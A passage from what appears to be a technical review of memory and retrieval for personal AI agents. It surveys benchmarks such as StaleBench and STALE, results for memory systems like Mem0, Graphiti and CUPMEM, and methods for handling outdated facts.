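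*P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that retrieval is only part of the difficulty. Models were given raw calendar and messenger logs and tested on questions about 100 fictional people. Some irrelevant messages were meant to mislead, because they seemed to fit a question but concerned somebody else. The cheaper models averaged between 48 and 62 per cent, and a stronger model reached 75.5 per cent. A common failure was to find relevant evidence but use only part of it. On questions about broader patterns in a person's life, 65 per cent of the unsuccessful answers left out facts needed to support the conclusion.

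Later studies show that models also answer personal questions wrongly when they have the right material, because they skip part of it, attach it to the wrong person or use information that has expired. These findings weaken the hope that better retrieval would fix most wrong answers, which was a reasonable reading of the PersonaBench result in 2025.

### Accuracy and cost of each approach

Jiang and colleagues make the cleanest comparison because they ran GPT-5.5 with each method on the same histories. For repeated search, the model ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can search files and read selected parts of them.

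| What GPT-5.5 worked from | Score on all tasks | Refinding an old item | Summarising an inbox | Tokens per request | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 53.4% | 48.8% | 27.5% | 417,200 | 22 seconds |
| Written profile | 49.4% | 6.2% | 31.0% | 5,300 | 24 seconds |
| Facts retrieved by Mem0 | 48.8% | 25.7% | 26.0% | 3,600 | 22 seconds |
| Repeated search with Codex | 53.2% | 55.6% | 65.2% | 131,600 | 48 seconds |

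On average across all tasks, loading the whole history used about 116 times as many tokens as Mem0 and scored less than five points higher, but results differed widely between tasks. A profile that records a love of gardening can guide a recommendation, but it can't help the user find one particular video about tomatoes. Mem0 has a similar weakness because it searches extracted facts rather than the original posts.

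Repeated search did best on both tasks that depend on particular messages or posts. It took twice as long as loading everything but used about a third of the tokens. That count leaves out the text the searches returned, so the real saving is smaller.

Many personal archives are too large for an agent to load in full. The agent can more realistically search for one narrow source, such as a single email thread or project folder, and then load all of it.

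Searching repeatedly does not help by itself. In the HippoCamp tests, Self-RAG could rewrite its query and search again, yet it was slower and less accurate than a single search. Results also depend heavily on the model. With the same file commands, GPT-5.2 answered twice as many questions correctly as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did better with ReAct's search index than with those commands. Yang and colleagues attribute the success of ChatGPT's agent mode to the way it lists folders, reads candidate files and revises its guess.

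*VisDocAgentBench* (2026) includes two cases of agents searching research papers that show how much opening a result can matter. In one, the first search found only a related example, but the agent opened it, found better clues and reached the right page. In the other, the agent kept searching around the wrong paper. The right page appeared only in its last search, ranked 34th, and the agent never opened it.

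People seem better than agents at dropping a search approach that isn't working. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compares the two on questions about document collections. When their first queries failed, people quickly changed strategy, while agents often tried small variations in wording and spent effort on questions they never solved. A builder can counter this with a rule that after two similar queries fail, the agent must try another source, a different date range or the name of someone involved.

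The same rule needs a stopping point. In that study, people were right 86 per cent of the time when they answered within a minute and 68 per cent when they needed more than ten minutes. The longer searches were probably harder to begin with. An agent that has spent ten minutes looking for "the usual place" should therefore show the user its best candidate and the booking it came from before reserving a table.

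## Choosing the current version of a fact

When Priya moves Saturday's dinner from 14 Alder Street to 9 Quay Road, both addresses stay in the user's mailbox. Both come from Priya and concern the same dinner, so an agent that finds the right thread still has to choose between them.

### Where outdated information comes from

Many stale items are old documents that nobody removed. People rarely delete an email after a later one corrects it, and a folder with this year's insurance policy usually holds last year's as well. People also have good reasons to keep old versions, for example to prove what a policy covered at the time of an accident, so an agent can't count on finding only current ones.

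A search index can also be out of date. If it last synced with the mailbox on Wednesday, a search on Friday will miss Priya's Thursday message.

An agent's own notes can also go out of date. Nakayashiki (2026) tests this in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*. On day 31, a simulated business agent's memory records that a discount lost customers and must not be used again. A new record withdraws that conclusion on day 68, but the note is still in memory, unchanged, on day 79, when the agent has to respond to a competitor's price cut. The agent would learn of the change if it followed the note's link to the record behind it.

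A model can also supply old facts because it learned from text collected before a certain date. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial agents on 94 tasks from seven companies. It attributed about 30 per cent of the information-retrieval failures in technology research tasks to stale training data, which models fell back on when their searches did not return current information. One task concerned the latest funding round of Harvey AI, which makes software for lawyers. The company had raised $160 million at a valuation of $8 billion. Claude Opus 4.6 described an earlier round of about $300 million at a valuation of about $3 billion, and did not warn that the figures might be old. It made the same error in both Claude Code and Cursor, so Lu and colleagues attribute the error to the model rather than the software around it.

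This last problem mainly affects public facts, such as prices, opening hours and visa rules, because a model is unlikely to have learned Priya's address in training. An agent can reduce the risk by stating such facts only when it has retrieved a source for them.

### Why similarity search does not prefer the newer version

Similarity search can fail to identify the current version of a fact. In an example from *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026), an agent has stored two statements about the cyclist Peter Sagan, an older one that puts him in the Bora-Hansgrohe team and a newer one that puts him in TotalEnergies. When the user asks which team he rides for now, the question names Sagan but neither team, so it resembles both statements about equally.

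A simplified model makes the reason clear. Treat the embedding of each statement as the sum of a part for the subject, *s*, and a part for the value, *v*, where *g* sets how much the value counts. The question contains only *s*. If *s* and *v* both have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, then

similarity(*s*, *s* + *g*·*v*) = 1 / √(1 + *g*²)

The result depends on *g* but not on which value the statement contains. With *g* at 0.4, both teams score 0.93. In practice, small differences in wording break the tie, regardless of which statement is newer. If a fact has *n* versions, the current one should therefore come first about one time in *n*.

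Murshed published StaleBench in November 2026 to measure this. It contains 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a footballer's team, a company's owner or a country's head of government. The facts and their dates come from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Murshed used 424 of the facts to tune the methods and the other 468 to test them. The software stores the statements in chronological order and then queries the current value of each fact.

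Plain similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0 per cent of the test questions and the current version first for 46.4 per cent. This is close to the even split that the simplified model predicts for facts with exactly two versions, which made up 423 of the 468 facts. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, the current one came first 28.9 per cent of the time.

A simple fix is to take the two most similar results and put the newer one first. This raised the share of correct first results from 46.4 to 92.5 per cent. For facts that had changed repeatedly, the share reached only 53.3 per cent, because the current version was often not among the top two. Considering more results would help with those facts, but it could also bring in a newer statement about somebody else and put that first.

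### When the model sees both versions

Sorting retrieved results by date can put the newer version of a fact first, but it does not remove the older one. Murshed measured how often the top five results contained both a current and an outdated version of the same fact, which is called contamination. This happened in 97.4 per cent of cases, both before and after sorting.

To test whether this matters, Murshed gave the top five results to two language models, Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6, and asked them the same questions. The table includes two methods that look up the subject named in the question and sort the statements about that fact by date. One keeps every version, and the other overwrites old versions when new ones arrive.

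| Method | Current version first | Both versions in top five | Qwen2.5 correct | GLM-4.6 correct | Qwen2.5, dates shown | GLM-4.6, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Top two sorted by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Name lookup, all versions kept | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
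| Name lookup, old versions overwritten | 98.9% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

The two name-lookup methods returned the same first result for all 468 questions, but without dates, overwriting raised accuracy by 65.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and 29.5 for GLM-4.6. Only the lower-ranked results differed, so they must account for the gap. A developer who checked only the first result would have rated the two methods as equal.

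Sorting by date even made Qwen2.5 less accurate than plain search. Murshed traced this to the order of the statements. Qwen2.5 was right 99.1 per cent of the time when given only the current statement, 85.0 per cent when an old statement came before it, and 31.4 per cent when the old statement came after it. The model tended to repeat whichever version came last, and sorting newest first puts older versions closer to the question. Reversing the order of the date-sorted results raised its accuracy from 32.9 to 70.3 per cent. GLM-4.6 was much less sensitive to order, but one old statement still lowered its accuracy by at least 35 points.

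A method can lower its contamination figure by losing the current version of a fact, because a list that contains only outdated versions has no contradiction and counts as uncontaminated. Murshed always reports contamination alongside the share of lists that include the current version.

In October, *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of an old fact. The study used an existing test made of numbered statements, in which a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one. Many of the later statements are deliberately false. For example, one statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, but a later one names Thomas Kyd, so Kyd is the right answer within the test.

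For 74 questions, the researchers gave each model four statements: the newest version of the fact and three unrelated statements. They then replaced one of the unrelated statements with the old version and asked again. The instructions explained the numbering rule both times. Accuracy fell from 100 to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 100 to 87.8 per cent for the newer and larger Qwen3 14B. In all 50 wrong answers, the model gave the old value.

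Retrieving more text also made it harder for Qwen2.5 to choose between versions of a fact. Its accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45 to 32 per cent as the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the text always included the newest statement.

These results probably overstate the problem for private facts. The old statements often match what the models learned in training, while the new ones contradict it, so Poikarayil and colleagues can't tell how much of the effect comes from age alone. Training doesn't give a model a competing answer about where Priya is holding dinner. The lack of a competing answer may also help explain why showing dates worked so well in StaleBench, where Qwen2.5 14B could answer only 8.8 per cent of the questions without retrieved text.

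Asking the model to do less at once can help. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini on the same numbered statements. The model listed every statement that matched the question, and a separate step then picked the one with the highest number. Average accuracy was 78.0 per cent, up from 67.2 per cent when the model answered directly, and on the longest history it rose from 61 to 82 per cent. Most of the gain seems to come from making the list, because it hardly mattered whether a model or ordinary software then picked the newest entry. The method did not help with chat histories, where it answered 26 of 45 questions correctly, compared with 29 for the direct approach.

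### When later messages use shorter names

Overwriting works only if the software recognises that two statements describe the same fact. That is easy when both contain the full name "Marcelo Ebrard", but people usually give a full name once and then shorten it. Murshed therefore repeated the test with shorter names in the later statements, such as "Ebrard", "M. Ebrard" or, for the Los Angeles Rams, "Los Angeles". The question and the first statement about each fact kept the full name. The table shows how often the current version came first.

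| Method | Full names | Short names wherever available |
|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity | 46.4% | 11.1% |
| Top two sorted by date | 92.5% | 73.7% |
| Overwrite if the texts are similar enough | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Overwrite if the full name matches exactly | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Overwrite if the spelling is close | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| Overwrite using a list of short names | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Close spelling, applied to the question too | 98.9% | 83.1% |
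| List of short names, applied to the question too | 99.4% | 91.2% |

When later statements shorten a name, retrieval favours old information instead of choosing between versions at random. The oldest statement has the same full name as the question, so it gets a higher similarity score than its replacements. Emails often follow the same pattern. An invitation gives the occasion, date and address, while the correction may read only "change of plan, come to Marta's".

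Exact matching was affected most because it did not match "Ebrard" with "Marcelo Ebrard" and so stored the update as a separate fact. This split 89.3 per cent of facts across several entries. Applying the name matching to the question as well as the stored statements helped considerably and needed no extra information.

Murshed also used GLM-4.6 to decide whether each new statement described the same fact as one of four stored candidates. With short names, this method put the current version first only 45.9 per cent of the time. The right candidate was usually among the four, but the model often returned no match. Unlike the list-based methods, the model had no list of names, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

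A personal agent can start with the user's address book, which links full names, nicknames and email addresses. Spelling alone can't connect "Mum" to her full name, and in Murshed's tests it could not connect the nickname "VR46" to the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi. The agent can't tell from a list of names which of two Leilas a message means, so it also needs the sender, the other recipients or the rest of the thread.

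### How Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem replace facts

Murshed then tested three memory products on 150 of the facts. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 14B answered correctly when given each product's top five results without dates. Qwen2.5 14B also managed the stored memories, except where the table names GLM-4.6.

| System | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, release 0.1.118 | 72.0% | 50.0% |
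| Mem0, release 2.0.11 | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Graphiti, as installed | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid entries ranked first | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| LangMem with GLM-4.6 | 61.3% | 41.3% |
| Plain similarity search | 57.3% | 42.7% |

In the older release of Mem0, a model compares each new statement with similar stored memories and decides whether to add, update or delete a memory. It made 149 updates and 31 deletions on the version with full names. Some updates changed a memory's link to its source but left the old text in place. The current version came first for 91.3 per cent of questions when judged by the links, but for only 57.3 per cent when judged by the text. A developer who relied on the links would badly overestimate how well the product worked.

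The newer release only adds memories during normal storage. It turned 329 statements into 857 memories and replaced none of them. Developers can still update a memory through a separate command, but an agent that stores what it reads without using that command will accumulate old versions.

Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the memory service Zep, keeps contradicted entries but marks them as invalid. In data containing 179 replacements, it marked 157 entries as invalid, but its default search ignored these markings and returned invalid entries alongside valid ones. When Murshed ranked the valid entries first, without changing the stored data, the share of correct answers rose from 59.3 to 89.3 per cent.

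LangMem, made by the software company LangChain, rewrites existing memories and adds new ones. It did better than Mem0 with Qwen2.5. With GLM-4.6, it combined statements into career histories, such as a list of all the teams Valentino Rossi had raced for. About a quarter of the top memories mentioned years after 2020, when the data ended, so the model had evidently added facts from its training. A personal agent that did this could mix its general knowledge with the user's records without showing which was which.

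Murshed also rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a model reviews the five stored facts nearest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. With GLM-4.6 making the decisions, 98.0 per cent of answers on full names were correct, more than with any of the three products. With Qwen2.5, ERASE also deleted facts unrelated to the new statement. For 13.3 per cent of the questions, no version of the fact remained in the results.

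These comparisons show that a feature listed in a product's documentation may be missing from its current release or have no effect on its default search. A developer can test for this by storing two versions of a fact and asking for the current one. The comparisons cover few facts and only two models, so they do not support a general ranking of the products.

### Giving newer items a higher score

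Sorting only by date would put this morning's newsletter above everything else. A common compromise is to add a bonus for recency to the similarity score:

score = similarity + *λ*·*d*^age

Here *λ* is the largest possible bonus and *d* sets how quickly it fades. With *λ* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.99 per day, an item from today gets a bonus of 0.1, which halves about every 69 days. The example below uses invented similarity scores for two requests, one for a party's venue and one for the user's passport number.

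| Request | Item | Similarity | Age | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | New venue email | 0.80 | 2 days | 0.098 | 0.898 |
| Venue | Old venue email | 0.82 | 120 days | 0.030 | 0.850 |
| Passport number | Recent booking email | 0.78 | 1 day | 0.099 | 0.879 |
| Passport number | Note with the number | 0.85 | 3 years | 0.000 | 0.850 |

The formula corrects the venue, but it also ranks a booking email that merely mentions a passport above the user's note of the passport number, even though the number is still valid.

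A smaller bonus would fix this example. The new venue email ranks first if *λ* is above 0.029, and the passport note ranks first if *λ* is below 0.071, so 0.05 works for both requests. But if the old venue email had a similarity of 0.85 instead of 0.82, *λ* would have to be above 0.073, and no single value would work for both. The formula counts age against every item, although venues and passport numbers go out of date at very different rates.

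In StaleBench, this kind of scoring ranked the current version first for 78.4 per cent of questions, even after Murshed tuned it. It did better than plain similarity but worse than sorting the top two results by date. Both versions still appeared in 93.6 per cent of the top-five lists.

One solution is to exempt lasting facts. OpenClaw's *feat(memory): Add opt-in temporal decay for hybrid search scoring*, a change to the agent's code, lowers the search scores of dated daily notes as they age but not those of the main memory file or topic files. By default, a daily note's score halves every 30 days, so after 120 days it keeps one-sixteenth. A passport number in the main memory file would keep its full score. For files that are neither daily notes nor exempt, the feature calculates age from the last modification, so fixing a typo in an old file could make its contents look new. The feature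 was off by default when the developers added it.

*FadeMem* (2026) describes a more selective penalty. When a new memory arrives, a language model compares it with similar older ones. The software weakens any older memory that contradicts the new one, and weakens it more when the age gap is larger. Nothing contradicts the passport number, so it would escape this penalty, although FadeMem also lets memories fade over time. The penalty still depends on recognising that two memories describe the same fact, which short names make difficult.

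### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Benefit | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sort results by date | Simple, and needs no changes to storage | Leaves old versions in the context |
| Overwrite the old version | Removes the contradiction and saves space | A wrong match destroys an unrelated fact |
| Mark it invalid but keep it | Allows mistakes to be undone | Uses more storage, and search must respect the mark |
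| Show dates to the model | Lets the model choose the newer version | Needs a reliable date on every item |
| Re-read the source before acting | Catches changes made since a note was written | Takes time, and the agent must choose what to check |

When Murshed's software matched facts by text similarity, 73 of its 482 overwrites replaced a different fact, and 26 facts disappeared from memory altogether. A sister's new phone number could, for example, replace a friend's, with no copy left to restore.

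Marking entries as invalid avoids this. With good name matching, it was as accurate as overwriting (97.2 per cent), but it kept 995 entries where overwriting kept 467. For text notes, the extra storage is modest. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) also links each replaced fact to its replacement and keeps the original observations. An agent with such links could answer both "Where is the dinner?" and "Where was it going to be?"

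Keeping old versions can still cause errors if the model sees them. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a model answered 72 of 81 questions correctly when each version had its own dated entry and 79 of 81 when one prose passage covered the history. "Dinner is at 9 Quay Road, moved from Alder Street on Thursday" is less likely to cause errors than two separate addresses. LangMem's career histories show that prose can also contain errors, particularly when the model adds facts of its own.

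Showing dates is the easiest remedy, and in StaleBench it worked nearly as well as overwriting, but it depends on the dates being right. When Murshed shuffled the dates, the share of correct first results from sorting by date fell from 92.5 to 48.4 per cent. Overwriting was unaffected because it used the order in which statements arrived. Shuffling the order of arrival instead reduced the share for overwriting by exact name from 97.2 to 47.2 per cent and did not affect sorting by date.

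Old information can realistically reach an agent after newer information. For example, a user might connect an old email account in December, and the software might then import messages from March. An agent that keeps whichever item arrived last may replace a current address with an old one, leaving no contradiction to reveal the mistake. When an old report arrived last for a quarter of Murshed's facts, overwriting by exact name was right only 72.9 per cent of the time. Overwriting only if the new item had a later date restored accuracy to 97.2 per cent, provided the dates were correct.

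Re-reading the source is the best protection against an outdated note, but agents may not check the right note. In Nakayashiki's test, the agent had six notes and could look up the records behind two of them before deciding. One note, a ban on discounts, was outdated. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, seldom checked it. They followed the ban in 77.3 per cent of the main trials and 74.7 per cent in a repeat run.

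The models usually followed the current record once they saw it, but they had trouble choosing which notes to check. When Nakayashiki made sure that one of the two lookups went to the outdated note, decisions in line with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Showing the date of the latest record beside each note did not noticeably change which notes the models checked, perhaps because several records had changed and the dates did not show which changes mattered.

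In a version with three notes that contained restrictions, Nakayashiki added a one-sentence instruction telling the models to prefer checking notes that state a limit on one of the options. Decisions in line with the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. The result comes from one small scenario in which the outdated restriction was also the one that mattered most, so the rule may work less well elsewhere. Allowing four lookups instead of two also helped, with the models reaching the outdated note in 88.7 per cent of trials.

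A personal agent usually has fewer important facts to check than that business agent. Before it sends the dinner email, it needs to confirm only the address and the recipient, and it can confirm the address by searching Priya's messages once more. It should search the mailbox itself rather than a synced copy, which might be as old as the note.

### What these tests leave open for mail and documents

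In StaleBench, the newest statement is always correct because facts arrive in the order in which they became true. In email, an outdated fact can appear after its correction. Someone may reply on Friday with Monday's invitation quoted underneath, so the newest message contains the old address. A guest who missed the change may write "see you at Priya's!" after everyone else knows about Quay Road. In both cases, choosing the newest mention gives the wrong answer, and the agent has to consider who wrote the message and whether that person decides the venue.

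The statements in StaleBench are also short, complete sentences that assert something definite. Murshed left out ambiguous updates, such as "maybe Marta's instead?", which proposes a change without making it, and explicit retractions, such as "ignore my last message", which doesn't repeat what it withdraws. The test has no pronouns or conversations, and it does not cover unstated changes, such as a move to another city that makes a stored gym membership useless.

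Many personal facts have more than one current value. A friend can have a work number and a private one, and a project can have two valid contracts. Murshed ran a larger version of the test that included such facts. Software that kept one value per fact returned 89.0 per cent of the currently valid values, even though it matched facts perfectly. A method that kept everything and favoured recent items returned 94.0 per cent. An agent that treats a new phone number as a replacement may delete one that still works.

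These tests do not cover choosing between versions of a document. Two versions of a contract may differ in only one clause, and the file with the later modification date may be an abandoned draft. The signed version is the one that counts, even if someone edited another copy later. To find it, an agent would have to look for a signature, a message with the words "final version attached", or the copy that both parties received.

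Sometimes nothing in the archive shows which version of a fact is current. *MoM* (2026) tested memory systems with two conflicting reports of an object's location and no sign of which was newer or more reliable. A system that accepted the report that arrived last was right only by chance. One that recorded the conflict and used a later check to resolve it reached 97.9 per cent accuracy after that check. Graphiti, which usually chose one report as soon as the second arrived, reached 39.3 per cent after the check.

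Until such a check is available, the agent's best option is to ask the user. Models seem to do this poorly. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested them on conflicts in personal memory that the stored evidence could not resolve, and they were weakest at seeking clarification. If Priya and Marta each send a different address on Saturday morning, a good agent would show the user both messages before writing to Leila.

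## Noticing that a life change has made stored facts wrong

Suppose an agent's memory holds the note "cycles to work every day", and the user later mentions that their leg cast has to stay on for six more weeks. Date-based ranking, which did well in StaleBench, can't help because no message describes a new way of getting to work, so there is no newer fact to rank first. The agent has to infer from general knowledge that someone in a leg cast doesn't cycle.

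Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict. The new message, combined with general knowledge, must make the old fact false, and no message may say so outright, as "I no longer cycle" would. They distinguish two types:

- In a same-attribute conflict (Type I), the new message implies a different value for the same attribute. A user who said they lived in Seattle later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland.
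- In a linked-attribute conflict (Type II), a change in one attribute undoes a fact about another. The broken leg changes the user's health, which rules out the cycling commute.

Linked-attribute conflicts are harder to notice because the two messages may have no words or subject in common. A search for "commute" is unlikely to return a complaint about a cast, even if the cast has changed how the user gets to work.

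### How the STALE test works

Chao and colleagues built 400 scenarios, half of each type. For each one, they drew an attribute, such as bedtime or commuting, from a list of 104 they compiled by hand. A language model wrote a statement about that attribute by an invented user, and another model wrote a later statement that undermined the first without mentioning it. At least one researcher reviewed each scenario. Each history contained 50 chats and about 150,000 tokens. The researchers put the two statements in separate chats and filtered the other, unrelated chats so that none revealed or reversed the change.

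Each scenario has three questions, 1,200 in total, which the researchers put to the system separately. For the cyclist, they are:

- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds: does the user still commute to the office by bike?
- A loaded question assumes that it does: since the user enjoys the daily ride, which new scenic route could they take tomorrow? A good answer rejects the assumption.
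- A dependent request mentions neither the bike nor the leg. The user has a meeting at the office tomorrow morning and wants to know the best way to get there. Suggesting a taxi passes, and suggesting the bike fails.

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 95.8 per cent of a sample of 240. For direct questions, an answer passed if it recognised that the old fact might no longer hold. Marking was stricter for dependent requests, where vague answers failed and Gemini rejected 7 of the 42 answers that human markers had accepted.

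### Results by model and memory system

The plain models received the whole history, except that the researchers removed some unrelated chats for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, which have shorter context windows. All the memory systems used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers. CUPMEM is Chao and colleagues' own remedy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Direct, same attribute | Direct, linked attribute | Loaded, same | Loaded, linked | Dependent, same | Dependent, linked | Overall |
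|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.0 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 42.0 | 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.0 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 7.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
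| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| LiCoMemory | 15.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Zep | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
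| A-Mem | 13.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| CUPMEM | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was far ahead of the other plain models, but its average fell from 64 per cent on same-attribute conflicts to 46 per cent on linked ones. Among the existing memory systems, only LightMem beat GPT-4o-mini without a memory system. All of these systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, so the results don't show how they would perform with a stronger one.

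Nearly every system failed on loaded questions, which assumed something that was no longer true. This failure matters because personal agents also run scheduled tasks. People with a leg in a cast seldom ask for cycling routes, but an instruction they gave in March to "plan my rides every Sunday" may still be running in June.

### Scores since May

Later studies report higher scores, but under different conditions. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three other models on the 200 linked-attribute scenarios. Without any special remedy, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3 per cent, Qwen3.5-122B 28.3 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 22.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, did much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro had in the original test. Differences in the set-up probably explain much of this. In *TRACE*, software first extracted short observations from the chats and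 gave the model at most 30 of them, and a different model marked the answers.

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 400 scenarios. It scored 39.5 per cent when it answered from a short selection of search results. Only 58 per cent of those selections contained both the old and the new statement, so the score partly reflects how well the search worked. Neither study gave a model the whole history. In September, *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) still cited 55.2 per cent as the best model's result.

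### Do systems retrieve the change and then ignore it?

Chao and colleagues conclude that systems often retrieve the new evidence but still act on the old information. Their retrieval figures come from one system, LightMem. The last column below is derived from LightMem's overall scores and does not appear in the paper.

| Question | New evidence retrieved | Wrong answers when retrieved | Wrong answers when not retrieved |
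|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 77.5% | 56.1% | about 87% |
| Loaded | 77.5% | 99.0% | about 100% |
| Dependent | 67.8% | 78.6% | about 97% |

The figures support the claim that retrieving the evidence is not enough. They also show that retrieval matters, because LightMem almost never handled a dependent request correctly without the new evidence. They don't show why GPT-4o-mini failed when it had the evidence. It may not have inferred that a cast rules out cycling, or it may have made the inference but not used it in its response. STALE has no control like the one used by Poikarayil and colleagues, who isolated the influence of an old fact by swapping a single statement, though only for replacements that the text stated openly.

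The plain models provide better evidence, because they had the same history in their context for all three questions. On same-attribute conflicts, Qwen3.5-27B answered 76 per cent of direct questions correctly but only 39 per cent of dependent requests. So in at least 37 per cent of the scenarios, it answered correctly about the change when asked directly but failed to apply it when planning. Strict marking explains only part of that gap. However, a direct question such as "does the user still cycle?" indicates what to check, so the model may not have noticed the change until it was asked.

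Xiong and colleagues describe a user who was always asleep by 10:30 p.m. but later took an evening job at a bookshop and began getting home after midnight. The landlord then offered $100 off the rent if the user would lock the courtyard gate at 10:15 every night. Without a remedy, the system correctly said that the bedtime had changed and refused to guarantee the old one. But when asked about the landlord's offer, it discussed the safety of going outside at night and missed that the user might be at work.

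Sun and He argue that such errors are hard to catch partly because fact-checking software usually looks for false claims in a draft answer, and an answer can rely on an outdated fact without stating it. Advice about a gate, for example, may not mention bedtime. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts for false claims, it found the outdated assumption in 88 per cent of answers to direct questions and all answers to loaded ones, but in only 38 per cent of answers to dependent requests.

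Their remedy also lists what has changed in the user's life and checks the draft against each change. A listed change can trigger a correction only if the software finds dated quotations for both the old and the new state. This raised the score across all 400 scenarios to 73.6 per cent, from 68.6 per cent for an earlier version of the checker. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the explicit pairing of old and new states, reached 69.2 per cent, so spelling out the change helped more than supplying extra text or computation.

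### CUPMEM: revising old facts when new ones arrive

CUPMEM does this work when it stores a message, before the user asks anything. With the cyclist, it would proceed as follows:

1. The software files facts under ten areas of life, which contain 33 narrower slots. "Cycles to work" goes into the slot for the current commute, under routine and transport.
2. When the chat about the cast arrives, a language model extracts what it reveals about the user's present circumstances. The software files the injury under health and mobility.
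3. The software compares the injury with existing facts in the same slot and adds, refines or replaces as needed. This is enough for a simple change of address, but it doesn't reach the commute.
4. A model predicts which other areas the change could affect. An injury can affect transport, so the cycling note becomes a candidate for revision. The software adds a few candidates from the rest of memory in case the prediction missed something.
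5. A model judges each candidate and can keep it, mark it as stale, replace it or record that the current value is unknown. The cast rules out cycling but doesn't reveal how the user now travels, so the software should archive the cycling note and mark the commute as unknown.
6. When a question comes in, the software identifies the facts it assumes and blocks any that are stale or unknown. The model then answers from the facts that are still active.

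With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. Most of the gain came from direct and loaded questions. On dependent requests, CUPMEM scored 32 and 43 per cent for the two types of conflict, less than Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved without memory software.

The older model may be part of the reason. When Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMEM with a Qwen model on 60 of the linked-attribute scenarios, it scored 75 per cent on dependent requests and 80.6 per cent overall, compared with 33.3 per cent overall for the same model without a remedy.

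CUPMEM is expensive because it repeats its checks for every chat. In that comparison, it used about 2 million tokens per scenario, nine times as many as the system without a remedy. TRACE, Xiong and colleagues' own method, checks stored facts only when an agent resumes a task. It used about 500,000 tokens and scored 58.9 per cent. In the original test, CUPMEM cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

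The fixed list of slots is another limit because real users have circumstances that fit none of them, though it keeps the search for affected facts manageable. Chao and colleagues describe CUPMEM as a prototype for this particular problem, not a general design for memory.

### PACMI: recording what each memory depends on

In October, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed in *PACMI* storing the links between memories, so that a change to one can spread to the others. For example, if a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the change could spread to the agent's note about restaurants near the user's Sydney home and to a dinner plan based on that note.

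1. The agent's memory already contains a "supports" link from the home city to the restaurant note and a "used by" link from the restaurant note to the dinner plan.
2. When the news of the move arrives, a language model compares it with up to six stored memories and labels each relation, for example as an update, a contradiction or unrelated. The software marks the Sydney address as superseded.
3. The software follows the links. It marks the restaurant note as needing verification and the dinner plan as historical only. A friend's address in Sydney has no link to the user's home, so it stays active.
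4. When the user asks about the present, the search adds 0.12 to the similarity score of an active memory and subtracts 0.22 from that of a superseded one. The old address would have to match the question better by 0.34 to draw level. For questions about the past, the search favours the old records instead.
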